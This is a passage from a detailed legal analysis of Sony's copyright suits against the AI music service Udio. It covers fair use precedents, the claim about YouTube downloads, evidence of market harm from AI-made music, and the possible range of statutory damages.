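The reproduction right covers making a copy but not keeping one, so Sony has to show that Udio made copies for the library or made more of them while running it. Moving the files to new servers or preparing them for another model would probably count as making more copies.

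*American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a New York case, may help Sony more here than *Bartz* does. Scientists at the oil company Texaco photocopied journal articles and filed them for later use. The Second Circuit held that this was not fair use, largely because the copies served the same purpose as extra subscriptions. Sony cites *Texaco* only on licensing markets, but the court's reasoning about stockpiled copies also fits the library claim.

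Udio can reply that courts have allowed permanent collections, such as Google's scans and iParadigms' collection of student essays. But those services needed their files every day to answer searches or check new essays. Udio says its finished model contains no copies of recordings, so it should be able to generate music without the collection. Udio's better argument is that it keeps the files to train improved models, which serves the same purpose as the original training. That argument would justify keeping all the files except those it never meant to train on.

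Sony could still win on the library claim if it loses on training. But that claim could fail if Udio downloaded a recording, trained on it once and then kept it only because it had to preserve evidence, since there may then be no separate library use for a judge to assess.

### Are recordings from YouTube like pirated books?

They are alike in the way that mattered most to Alsup, because Udio too could have bought most of the commercial recordings, and each ripped file took the place of a lawful copy.

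But unlike a pirate library, YouTube has the labels' permission to stream official music videos, so Udio can argue that its access was lawful at first. The comparison with piracy becomes much stronger if a court finds that Udio broke the law by bypassing YouTube's rolling cipher.

Under the Second Circuit's decision in *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), obtaining the recordings improperly could count against Udio without deciding whether its copying was fair use. In that case, critics of a self-help organisation published parts of a confidential course manual that a former student had given them. The court assumed that the critics had acted in bad faith and counted this against them on the first fair use factor, but still found that their use was probably fair. The Supreme Court has since expressed doubt in *Google v. Oracle* that bad faith belongs in the analysis.

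Sony also says Udio's own terms of service prove that it knew it needed permission. Since Udio launched, the terms have required users to let it train on whatever they upload. This is an effective debating point, but companies often ask for permission they might not need because they want to avoid a dispute.

### The Copyright Office's report

In May 2025, a few weeks before *Bartz*, the US Copyright Office released a report on generative AI training. The office concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. It said that whether training is transformative depends on what the finished model does, and rejected the idea that training always is.

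One of the Copyright Office's examples describes Udio's business almost exactly. The office said that a model trained on sound recordings to generate new ones is meant for the same market as the originals and serves the same purpose, entertainment. It considered training a model on the same recordings to remove unwanted distortion from audio more transformative. It also thought that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works should count against a developer but not decide the case by itself.

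The report doesn't bind courts, and the office issued it as a "pre-publication version". Its example still helps Sony, because the office applied *Warhol* specifically to music generators and came close to Sony's position on the first fair use factor.

### Pending cases on lyrics, books and music

The case closest to music is the publishers' first suit against Anthropic, before Judge Eumi Lee in California. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that Universal, Concord and ABKCO moved for partial summary judgment in March over the lyrics of 499 songs. Unlike Sony, the publishers say the output infringes as well as the training.

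Anthropic replied with its own motion in April, which PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) describes. It said it had trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted items, that this was fair use, and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces. In response to Anthropic's statement that it had no particular need for their lyrics, the publishers argued that a company with no need for a work has no good reason to copy it, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

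Udio would have trouble answering that argument. If it said Sony's recordings were not especially important, Sony could ask why Udio copied them. If it said it needed them for their quality, it would support Sony's claim that Udio wanted their creative expression. Sony already alleges that its popular recordings "had to be included" for the models to succeed.

Lee has given mixed signals. On 21 October she appeared open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, at the hearing where she called Anthropic's position "slippery", she was frustrated that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, Law360 reports. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that on 4 November a California judge dismissed publishers'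 claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them try again. Law360's summary of that ruling doesn't indicate that it was based on fair use.

A ruling may come sooner from the court where Sony sued Udio. Judge Sidney Stein has OpenAI's motions for summary judgment on fair use before him there, in a large group of combined cases. In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that training is fair use and calls these cases the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question.

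In a brief on the other side, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that *Warhol* has undermined many of the older decisions that AI companies cite, and that the Google Books, image search and *Sega* cases differ from AI training. It also says that earlier fair use cases do not dictate the result of later ones, even when the facts or technology are similar. Udio could use that last point to argue that *Ross* should not decide its case.

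In its Massachusetts case, Suno relies on much the same account of training as Udio. PayAuthors reports that Suno admitted in October 2026 to building its models by showing a program millions of recordings to derive statistical information. A decision in that case would be the one with facts closest to Udio's.

### Which decisions must a New York judge follow?

Federal trial judges in New York must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit. They may find other decisions persuasive, including those of other judges in the same courthouse, but don't have to follow them.

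| Decision | What the copier did | Was it fair? | Binding in New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Texaco* (Second Circuit, 1994) | Photocopied articles for researchers' files | No | Yes |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (Second Circuit, 2015) | Scanned whole books for a search index | Yes | Yes |
| *TVEyes* (Second Circuit, 2018) | Recorded television and showed clips to clients | No | Yes |
| *Google v. Oracle* (Supreme Court, 2021) | Reused Java code in Android | Yes | Yes |
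| *Warhol* (Supreme Court, 2023) | Licensed a portrait based on a photograph | First factor weighed against it | Yes |
| *Bartz* (California trial court, 2025) | Trained a chatbot on books and kept a pirated library | Training yes, pirated library no | No |
| *Kadrey* (California trial court, 2025) | Trained a chatbot on books | Yes, on the evidence in that case | No |
| *Ross* (Third Circuit, 2026) | Trained a legal search tool on headnotes | No | No |

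None of the binding decisions involved AI training. In the 2024 case, Judge Vargas would have to decide whether a music generator is more like Google's index or Warhol's portrait. Stein's ruling on OpenAI would not bind her, but a Second Circuit decision on an appeal from that ruling would. An appeal in the Suno case would go to the First Circuit in Boston, whose decisions do not bind federal courts in New York.

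### GEMA v. Suno and German law

The 2026 Munich judgment in *GEMA v. Suno* has even less authority in New York, because German law has no general fair use rule. GEMA collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, so the case concerned rights in songs, not recordings. GEMA sued Suno in January 2025, saying that the service produced tracks confusingly similar to well-known songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5".

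In Germany, copying a protected work without permission must fall under a specific exception in the copyright statute, rather than pass a four-factor test. The most relevant exception for AI covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. In November 2025 the same Munich court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. It held that a model that had memorised the lyrics contained copies of them, and that the exception did not cover those copies.

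The German exception has fixed rules on several points that US judges have to weigh case by case. It covers only works that the company could lawfully access. Copyright owners can opt out, but for online works the opt-out must be machine-readable. The company must also delete its copies once it no longer needs them for the analysis, so a permanent library like the one Sony describes would be difficult to defend.

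## Does AI-made music harm the market for Sony's recordings?

AI-made music may be costing Sony money, but nobody has publicly measured how much, or how much of it Udio caused. The best figures come from the streaming service Deezer, where AI-made tracks make up about half of new uploads on busy days but only a tiny share of genuine listening. Judges also disagree about which kinds of loss count legally.

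The fourth fair use factor, market harm, covers only losses from substitution, where people take something else in place of the original. If a parody puts people off a song, the resulting loss doesn't count. The *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, quotes the Supreme Court's description of this factor as "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use".

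Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided *Kadrey*, described three ways in which AI training might harm a copyright owner: the model might produce close copies, it might flood the market with competing works, or the owner might lose licence fees for training. Sony alleges all three. Trial judges have treated them very differently:

| Alleged harm | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* |
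|---|---|---|---|
| Close copies | Authors did not allege infringing output | Rejected | Users saw no headnotes, but the tool competed with Westlaw |
| Market dilution | Rejected | Accepted in principle, without evidence in that case | Did not arise |
| Lost training fees | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

### Sales lost to close copies

Few listeners are likely to use Udio to replace a particular recording. Anyone who wants "Billie Jean" can play it free on YouTube, which is easier than writing a prompt that produces "Midnight Denial".

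Losing business customers is a more realistic concern. Sony Music says companies that would otherwise license a recording could generate a soundalike "at virtually no cost". An advertiser that wants the mood of a 1980s hit might accept an imitation, although it would still need the songwriter's permission to use the tune.

This theory failed in *Kadrey*. Neither side's expert could make Meta's Llama model reproduce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract text. Chhabria noted that the Second Circuit had found no significant harm from Google's book search, even though it could reveal up to 16% of a book in scattered snippets.

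The labels' prompt tests of Udio produced much closer matches. Udio's prompt logs may show that ordinary customers get similar results, but they won't show whether those customers would otherwise have paid for the recording.

### Market dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on books from pirate libraries. On 25 June 2025 Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta, but he devoted much of his opinion to market dilution, an argument the authors had barely made.

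He reasoned that a person with a language model can produce books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. If a reader buys an AI-written romance novel instead of a human one, the human author loses a sale, even if the AI novel copies nothing. AI-written books can also make human ones harder to find in online shops. Courts had seldom worried about this because one similar book rarely does much damage, but a model can generate millions. Authors who expect to earn less have less reason to write, and copyright is supposed to prevent that.

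Chhabria expected AI-written books to hurt some authors more than others. He thought people who want an Agatha Christie novel would still buy one, but AI-written books could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. By the same logic, Michael Jackson's and Mariah Carey's recordings are among the safest in Sony's catalogue, while new singers and instrumental mood music are more exposed. Sony's emphasis on the popularity of its recordings therefore makes dilution harder to prove.

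Meta won because the authors had almost no evidence. They hadn't mentioned dilution in their complaint, and one of their experts had only briefly discussed reports of AI-written books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books, at least in the short term. Chhabria listed four questions that the authors had left unanswered:

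1. Can Llama itself produce competing books?
2. Do the AI-written books on sale compete with these authors' books, such as Sarah Silverman's memoir?
3. How many sales do the authors lose to them?
4. Would the threat be smaller if Meta could not train on copyrighted books?

Sony can easily show that Udio's models produce competing works, since the models make only music. Sony has also pleaded market dilution in detail. To prove lost sales, it will need its own streaming and licensing records, broken down by artist and genre.

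Sony will find it harder to show how much its own recordings contributed. Udio has since licensed music from Universal, Warner and others, and a model trained only on that music could probably produce a similar volume of music. In that case, Sony's real loss might be the fee Udio would have paid to include its catalogue. Sony can reply that Udio had no such licences when it launched, so the service customers actually used depended on unlicensed copying.

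Gaps in the evidence could hurt Udio as well, because Udio has the burden of proving fair use. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit found market harm without sales data, because people who can download a whole book free have an obvious reason not to buy it. Chhabria refused to make the same assumption about Llama, which doesn't give users the authors' books. Sony doesn't claim that Udio gives users its actual recordings either, so relying on *Hachette* alone would be unwise.

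### Which judges accept dilution?

Judge Alsup had already rejected the theory in *Bartz*. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which could also lead to "an explosion of competing works", and said copyright law was not concerned with that kind of competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because teaching children to write doesn't enable one person to generate countless books.

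*Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the journal of the Copyright Society, also notes that the two judges disagreed about market harm. The law firm Fenwick said Chhabria had given other authors a "roadmap" for pursuing the theory. The Copyright Office had already accepted the dilution theory in its May 2025 report and said there that AI-made works could dilute royalty pools.

But Chhabria's view did not decide *Kadrey*, so other judges can treat it as commentary. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, he found this kind of substitution only "potentially cognizable".

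No appeals court had resolved the disagreement by early December 2026. The Third Circuit's *Ross* decision is of limited help because Ross's tool was not generative.

### Can lawful imitation count as harm?

Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act is an obstacle to the dilution argument for music but not for books. It lets anyone imitate a recording, by permitting independently recorded sounds "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording".

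In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance". A federal appeals court let Midler sue under California law over the imitation of her distinctive voice. But that right belonged to Midler as the singer. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the owner of the original recording had no copyright claim over the imitation.

Udio can argue that Congress chose to let soundalikes compete with the originals. If a judge counts sales lost to lawful soundalikes against Udio, the fourth factor will give Sony some of the protection that Congress refused to give record labels. *Sega v. Accolade* also helps Udio, because the Ninth Circuit treated competition from Accolade's non-infringing games as legitimate.

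Sony can answer that section 114(b) excuses the imitation but not the copying that came before it. A studio band can learn a Carey song by listening to it, but Udio made exact copies of recordings and needs a defence for those copies.

Chhabria rejected a similar argument from Meta. Books in the same genre as the authors' books are usually lawful too, but he thought they could still count as harm because the authors' creative expression had made the model better at writing them. In *Sega*, by contrast, Accolade's games had not benefited from Sega's creative expression.

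Sony has the better reading of the fair use statute, which refers to the effect of "the use". Udio's use is the copying, which can harm the market through tracks that are themselves lawful. But section 114(b) is a good reason to count only part of the competition, since labels have always had to compete with human imitators. The relevant harm is the additional competition that Udio's copying made possible through the speed, volume and quality of its output.

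A judge may also weigh the harm against any public benefit. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria counted only benefits connected with creating new expression, so Llama's ability to help someone with their taxes hardly mattered. This approach favors Udio, whose customers make new songs, unless the judge agrees with Sony that machine-made music isn't the kind of expression copyright exists to encourage.

### How much AI-made music reaches listeners?

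Sony's figure of 864,000 Udio files a day, or ten a second, comes from a May 2024 article in Music Business Worldwide. Udio has admitted only that the article contains this figure. The figure covers everything the service generated, including abandoned drafts, private jokes and both files that each prompt produces.

In mid-2026 Deezer was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Two years earlier, Udio alone was reportedly generating almost ten times as many a day, so most of its tracks probably never reached a streaming service.

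The French streaming service Deezer identifies AI-made tracks with its own detection software. *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports that more than half of newly uploaded tracks were fully AI-generated on the busiest days of June 2026. Yet such tracks accounted for only 1–3% of all plays. Deezer also estimated that up to 85% of the plays of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning they were faked to collect royalties.

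If 85% of the plays of AI-made tracks are fake, real listening to those tracks makes up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on Deezer. On a service that divides $100 million in royalties by share of plays, that listening would earn AI-made tracks $150,000 to $450,000. If the service also paid for the fake plays, the total would be $1 million to $3 million. All record companies would share that loss, which would come from every AI generator's tracks, not just Udio's.

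Fraudulent plays don't fit the fourth factor well, because they can divert money from Sony without any listener choosing an AI-made track over a Sony recording. Deezer leaves these plays out of its royalty calculations. It now also deletes AI-made tracks used for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months.

Deezer's low listening figures for AI-made music may partly reflect its own policies. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer has kept more than 42 million AI-made tracks out of its recommendations and planned, by the end of 2026, to let users exclude such tracks from searches. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports that the company claims to filter 99.9% of AI-made music. That percentage can only be an estimate, because Deezer can't count tracks that its software misses.

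People may hear more AI-made music on other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track in a large collection isn't much listening, but the finding suggests that AI-made music reaches ordinary listeners as well as bots.

### Can listeners tell, and are musicians losing income?

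In the 2025 edition of the Deezer survey, 97% of participants failed a blind test with two AI-made songs and one human-made song. This supports Sony's claim that AI-made music can substitute for human-made music, at least when people listen casually. But the test used only three songs, so the result could depend heavily on which ones Deezer chose. The test also doesn't show how Udio's tracks would perform.

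The 2026 edition of the survey covered 9,000 people in eight countries, and 74% of the streaming users among them thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer contrasts this with the 57% of its new subscribers whose playlists contained some, but these were different groups of people. The survey also found that 41% of streaming users would like to filter out such music. Clear labels might therefore reduce substitution by helping these listeners avoid AI-made tracks.

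There is less evidence about income. In the same survey, 69% of respondents said fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, but an opinion poll doesn't measure what musicians earn. In December 2024 CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, published a study projecting that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. That figure is a forecast, and it concerns songwriters and composers more than record labels.

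Udio can point out that worldwide recorded music revenue grew 4.8% in 2024, the year Udio launched, according to IFPI, the record industry's international trade body. This evidence is weaker than Meta's evidence about sales of particular books, because total revenue can rise while some artists lose listeners. Revenue might also have risen faster without AI-made music.

### What does Udio's ban on downloads change?

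Udio stopped letting users download their tracks in autumn 2025, when it settled with Universal. Probably very few of the 90,000 AI-made tracks that Deezer received each day in 2026 were therefore new ones from Udio, though users could still have uploaded tracks they had saved earlier.

The ban helps Udio most on streaming royalties and soundalikes for advertisements, because users need to take a track out of Udio for either purpose. It helps less with listening time, because Sony Music says that listening to tracks on Udio's own platform also reduces the market for its recordings. This is plausible, but Sony would need evidence that Udio's users would otherwise have played Sony's music.

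Sony can also argue that the download ban came too late to excuse the original copying. Udio launched a service that let users exploit their tracks for "both personal and commercial purposes". Sony quoted this wording from Udio's terms in July 2026, although Udio had apparently told the court in April that it had been removed. If Udio won on fair use, it might also be free to allow downloads again once its agreements with the labels permitted them.

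Because a judge has to consider what would happen if Udio's conduct became widespread, Sony can cite tracks from Suno and any other generator that trained without permission. This partly makes up for the lack of figures on Udio. But Chhabria still expected the authors to show that Llama specifically could produce books that competed with theirs.

### Lost fees for training licences

The easiest loss for Sony to describe is the fee Udio would have paid for a training licence. Sony says Udio has licensed works for training from Universal, Warner, the independent labels' agency Merlin, the distributor Believe, the publisher Kobalt and the National Music Publishers' Association. Sony argues that because Udio pays for these licences, it cannot claim that no market for them exists.

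The deals with Universal and Warner are imperfect evidence of a market price, because Udio was also paying to end lawsuits. The deals with Merlin and Believe may be better evidence, since neither was a plaintiff in the 2024 case and both handle recordings, while Kobalt and the publishers' association mainly represent songs.

Sony's main authority is *Texaco*, the photocopying case. Publishers were already selling photocopying licences through a central agency, so the court counted the fees Texaco had avoided as market harm. It counted lost fees only in licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It also said that copying without payment is less fair "when there is a ready market or means to pay".

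Sony says a ruling for Udio would destroy the market for training licences, because "no rational company will pay for what it can take for free". This is probably too strong, since a company might still pay for better files, access to unreleased material, or permission to use artists' names and voices. But labels would have much less bargaining power if AI companies could legally train on their recordings without a licence.

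### Is the argument circular?

The usual objection to counting a lost license fee as market harm is that Sony has lost a fee only if Udio needed permission, which the court is still deciding. Every defendant who claims fair use has avoided paying for the use. If that alone counted as harm, the copyright owner would always win on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market.

Chhabria was sympathetic to the dilution argument, but he rejected the authors' claim to lost training fees as a clear loser. He thought it was irrelevant whether a market for training licences existed, because authors had no legal right to control that market when the use was transformative. Alsup reached the same conclusion in *Bartz*.

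The Second Circuit has also limited *Texaco*. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher reproduced Grateful Dead concert posters at reduced size in an illustrated history of the band, after failing to agree a licence with the owner. The court held that this was fair use and that the lost fee didn't count as market harm, because the book used the posters for a different purpose. It added that a publisher's willingness to pay for images doesn't prevent it from relying on fair use. Udio can make the same argument about its licences, which may have been cheaper and safer than years of litigation.

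Sony replies that *Bill Graham* protects only transformative uses. If a judge finds that Udio copied recordings mainly to make more music for the same audience, *Texaco* is the closer precedent and the lost licensing fees count as market harm. If the judge finds the training highly transformative, *Bill Graham* probably excludes those fees. The fee argument is therefore unlikely to save Sony's case if Sony loses on the purpose of the copying, but it could strengthen the case considerably if Sony wins on that point.

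The trial judge in *Ross* took the approach Sony wants. The law firm FKKS reports that he counted harm to future opportunities to license AI training data as well as harm to Westlaw itself. He had already found that Ross copied the headnotes for much the same purpose as Thomson Reuters's own. The Copyright Office also said in its May 2025 report that the fourth factor should weigh more against unlicensed training where licences are available or likely to become available.

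The facts also favour Sony more than they did the writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey*. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but found that publishers generally didn't hold the training rights and that no organisation could license them collectively for authors. Record companies usually control large catalogues, so an AI company can license hundreds of thousands of recordings in a few negotiations.

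### The licence in Udio's own terms of service

Sony also relies on the clause in Udio's terms that makes users license their uploads for training. The clause is much weaker evidence of a market than Udio's deals with music companies. Users grant the licence as a standard condition of using the service, and the clause promises them no payment. The licence also covers storing, modifying and publishing uploads, for which Udio might need permission even if training is fair use. The clause gives no indication of what Udio would have paid to train on Sony's catalogue.

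## What could Udio have to pay or stop doing?

Udio will owe Sony nothing in the 2026 case if it wins on both fair use and the YouTube claim. If it loses on both, it could in theory owe about $4.6 billion for 30,117 recordings. But if the court found that Udio had infringed innocently, it could set the copyright damages for those recordings as low as $6 million. The court could also order Udio to stop copying Sony's music and perhaps to give up models it has already trained.

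### The range for each recording

A copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages at any time before final judgment. Section 504 of the Copyright Act, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, sets the ordinary award at between $750 and $30,000 per work. If the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, the maximum rises to $150,000. If the infringer proves that it didn't know it was infringing and had no reason to think so, the minimum falls to $200.

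| Finding | Per recording | 333 recordings (2024 case) | 30,117 recordings (2026 case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilful, maximum | $150,000 | $50 million | $4.52 billion |
| Ordinary, maximum | $30,000 | $10 million | $904 million |
| Ordinary, minimum | $750 | $250,000 | $22.6 million |
| Innocent, minimum | $200 | $67,000 | $6.0 million |

These totals assume one award for every recording. A single award covers all the infringements of a work in one lawsuit, so Udio would owe the same for a track it downloaded once as for a track it downloaded, converted and used to train five models.

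Suing over the songs as well as the recordings wouldn't double the total. In *EMI Christian Music Grp., Inc. et al. v. MP3tunes, LLC et al*, a 2016 decision about an online music storage service, the Second Circuit allowed only one award for a song and its recording, even if different companies own them.

A jury normally sets the amount within each range, as the Southern District of New York confirmed in *Reservoir Media Management Inc. v. Craze Productions et al* (2015). Jury awards can be unpredictable. In a dispute over 440 television episodes, a judge awarded Columbia Pictures $8.8 million. The defendant persuaded the Supreme Court in 1998 that he had a right to a jury, and the jury then awarded Columbia $31.7 million.

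### Damages for bypassing YouTube's protections

The claim that Udio bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher carries separate damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. At one act per recording, the maximum is about $75 million. That is under 2% of the maximum for copyright infringement, but it would be the only money Sony could still claim if Udio won on fair use.

It is unclear how a court would count the acts. The limit of one award per work doesn't apply here, so if Udio saved three uploads of the same track, Sony could argue that those were three acts. Udio could answer that running one program on a long list of addresses was a single act.

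### Does an album count as one work?

For statutory damages, all the parts of a compilation count as one work. The Second Circuit applied that rule to albums in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions, Inc.* (Wood, 2010). Two songwriters had released *Songs for Dogs* and *Songs for Cats*, albums of ten songs each. A wholesaler then sold digital copies without permission, both as albums and as separate songs. The songwriters sought 40 awards, for 20 songs and two sets of infringers, but received four because they had issued the songs as albums. They had demanded more than $1 million, and the awards totaled $2,400.

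If Sony's list consisted entirely of complete ten-track albums, and Sony had never issued any of the tracks separately, the 30,117 recordings would count as about 3,012 works. The maximum would then fall from $4.52 billion to about $452 million. But if every recording came from a different album, the rule wouldn't reduce the total, because Sony could still receive an award for each album.

The rule probably won't save Udio much in practice. A year after *Bryant*, the same judge had to decide how it applied when Sony and other labels, which sold their tracks individually on iTunes, sued the file-sharing service LimeWire. In *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al*, Wood (2011) allowed a separate award for each track that was available individually when people infringed it. She gave the example of a label that releases a four-song album and also sells two of the songs separately. It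 would get three awards: one for each of those two songs, and one for the album containing the others.

The Second Circuit took the same approach in *MP3tunes*. An EMI executive had testified that 95 to 98 percent of the company's catalogue was available as singles. The court still described one award per album as the ordinary rule for tracks sold only as part of an album, so *Another Tortured DMCA Online Safe Harbor Ruling*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, went slightly too far in concluding that the album rule seemed to be "defunct" because almost every modern song comes out as a digital single.

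If 95% of the recordings on Sony's list were available separately, about 1,500 would not be. Even if every ten of those came from the same album and counted as one work, Sony could still seek damages for about 28,760 works, up to $4.31 billion.

Sony still needs evidence that each track was available separately when Udio copied it. In its complaint, Sony Music Entertainment (2026) says it has commercially exploited every listed recording "at all relevant times", but not that each was available separately. Sony's digital sales records should provide that evidence.

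Udio could object to paying twice for the same album if one of its tracks is in the 2024 case, another is in the 2026 case, and Sony issued both tracks only on that album.

### Registration deadlines

Late registration could remove more recordings from the calculation than the album rule would. Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, an owner generally can't get statutory damages or legal fees for a published work if the infringement began before registration, unless the owner registered the work within three months of publication.

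The main text of Sony's complaint doesn't give the recordings' registration dates. For each recording made since February 1972, a court would have to compare the registration date with the date Udio first copied the recording. Udio's later copies probably wouldn't help Sony, because courts in New York treat a continuing series of infringements as starting with the first one. If 5% of the recordings were registered too late, the maximum would fall by about $226 million, though Sony could still claim its actual losses on those recordings.

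Udio (2026) also argues that some of the registrations are invalid. An ordinary mistake on a form is unlikely to invalidate one. In *MP3tunes*, the Second Circuit noted that an inaccurate certificate is invalid only if, among other things, the applicant knew about the error.

A different rule applies to recordings made before 15 February 1972. Their owner can get statutory damages only for unauthorised uses that occur more than 90 days after the U.S. Copyright Office adds the recordings to its public index. If Sony listed its older recordings after Udio had collected its data, the original copying wouldn't qualify. Sony might then rely on its allegation that Udio keeps reusing the files for new models. A later use could still qualify, but Sony would have to prove when it happened.

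### Was Udio innocent, wilful or neither?

Udio's state of mind could change the total damages far more than the album rule could. Music Business Worldwide reports that Udio argues in its August 2026 answer that any infringement was innocent, and asks for damages as low as $200 a work. Udio made the same request in the 2024 case, and Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno made it in its answer too.

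The plea looks weak because Udio can hardly say it didn't know commercial music was under copyright. In October 2023, before Udio launched, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office that AI models needed huge amounts of content, much of which "will be subject to copyright". Sony describes the firm as one of Udio's chief investors. An investor's statement doesn't prove what Udio's engineers knew, but the point was common knowledge in the industry.

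Udio's better argument is that it thought the copying was fair use. Before the 2024 lawsuit, it told the labels that "an unbroken line of cases" supported it. This belief may help Udio show that it didn't infringe wilfully. It is less useful for proving that any infringement was innocent, because Udio must also have had no reason to believe it was infringing. Congress required courts to waive statutory damages for infringers who reasonably believed their use was fair, but only if they are nonprofit schools, libraries or archives, their staff, or public broadcasters.

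Sony can also rely on section 402(d) of the Copyright Act. Under that section, a court must give no weight to a defendant's claim that it infringed innocently if a proper copyright notice appeared on the published recording to which the defendant had access. The notice for a recording is a P in a circle, with the year and the owner's name, and it belongs on the disc, its label or its container. Section 401(d) sets a matching rule for other works, with an exception only for nonprofit and broadcasting defendants who reasonably believed their use was fair.

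Sony Music Entertainment says it puts the symbol and the owner's name in the descriptions of its YouTube uploads. But Congress wrote the rule for physical products, and a web page isn't obviously a label or container. People at Udio might never see the description if a program saves only the audio.

Sony can also point to two federal appeals court decisions, though neither binds a New York court. In *BMG v. Gonzalez* (2005) and *Maverick v. Harper* (2010), the courts refused to let people who had downloaded songs claim innocent infringement, because CDs in shops carried copyright notices. The Supreme Court declined to review *Harper*, but Justice Samuel Alito wrote that there was a strong argument that the rule about notices didn't apply to downloaded files.

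Udio may point out that the wholesaler in *Bryant* counted as innocent even though it had received albums with copyright notices on them. But the wholesaler had a contract that appeared to allow digital sales and promised that those sales wouldn't infringe anyone's copyright, while Udio had no such promise from Sony.

Sony would have to prove wilfulness separately. In *Bryant*, Wood required proof that the infringer knew it was infringing or "recklessly disregarded the possibility". Sony's warning letter came after Udio's launch, so it can't show what Udio thought when it collected the original data. It would be much stronger evidence about any copies Udio made for later models. The training licence in Udio's user terms is weak evidence of wilfulness, since Udio may have asked for it as a precaution.

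If Udio loses on fair use, the court seems more likely to make an ordinary award than to find that the infringement was innocent. Sony's chance of getting more depends mainly on Udio's internal messages from when it was collecting its data. A message from an engineer warning that the downloads were illegal would damage Udio's case much more than the user terms would. Without such evidence, Udio could cite the 2025 chatbot rulings to argue that the law was unsettled.

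The ordinary range still runs from $22.6 million to $904 million for the whole list. Courts in New York also consider what the infringer saved or earned, what the owner lost, how well the award would deter others, and how both sides behaved. Sony can cite the licence fees Udio avoided and its refusal to identify its training data before the first lawsuit. Udio can point to its later licences and argue that Sony has lost little.

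### Could the total be unconstitutional?

The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits statutory damages, but courts rarely find that an award exceeds that limit. Under a 1919 Supreme Court decision, an award is unconstitutional if it is so severe as to be "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable".

Appeals courts have upheld large awards against individuals under this test. Jammie Thomas-Rasset had to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs online, or $9,250 per song, and Joel Tenenbaum had to pay $675,000 for 30 songs, or $22,500 a song. Neither had made money from the songs.

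Udio's best argument would be about the total award rather than the amount per song. In *Parker v. Time Warner* (2003), a privacy class action, the Second Circuit suggested that thousands of small statutory awards could add up to an unconstitutional sum. The court didn't decide the point, and Sony could say that the total here is high only because Udio copied so many recordings. A judge would be more likely to use this argument to reduce a multibillion-dollar verdict than an award near the statutory minimum.

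The *MP3tunes* decision offers little guidance. The court upheld a cut in one award from $7.5 million to $750,000, but that award was for punitive damages under state law, which judges review by a different test.

### What have others paid?

The closest comparison in AI is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which followed the ruling against its library of pirated books. The settlement came to about $3,000 a book. At that price, the 30,117 recordings would cost Udio about $90 million.

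Anthropic paid for fewer than 500,000 works, a small share of the files it had downloaded. Many of the files were duplicates, and the settlement covered only books that met registration requirements much like those Sony faces. The settlement also reflected the risk of a trial over piracy, so $3,000 isn't a market price for permission to train.

In 2011, during a trial over damages, LimeWire agreed to pay record companies $105 million to settle their lawsuit. The companies had identified about 11,205 recordings, so the settlement came to roughly $9,400 per recording. They had already won on liability, so LimeWire had less bargaining power than Udio has now.

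The largest verdict came in *Sony v. Cox*, where a Virginia jury in 2019 ordered the internet provider Cox to pay $1 billion to Sony and other music companies because its customers had shared 10,017 works. An appeals court threw out the award in 2024 and ordered a new trial on damages. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Cox wasn't liable at all, because providing internet access to known infringers doesn't make a company responsible for their infringement.

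| Outcome | Approximate amount per work | Equivalent for 30,117 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement, 2025 | $3,000 | $90 million |
| Thomas-Rasset judgment, 2012 | $9,250 | $279 million |
| LimeWire settlement, 2011 | $9,400 | $282 million |
| Tenenbaum judgment, 2013 | $22,500 | $678 million |
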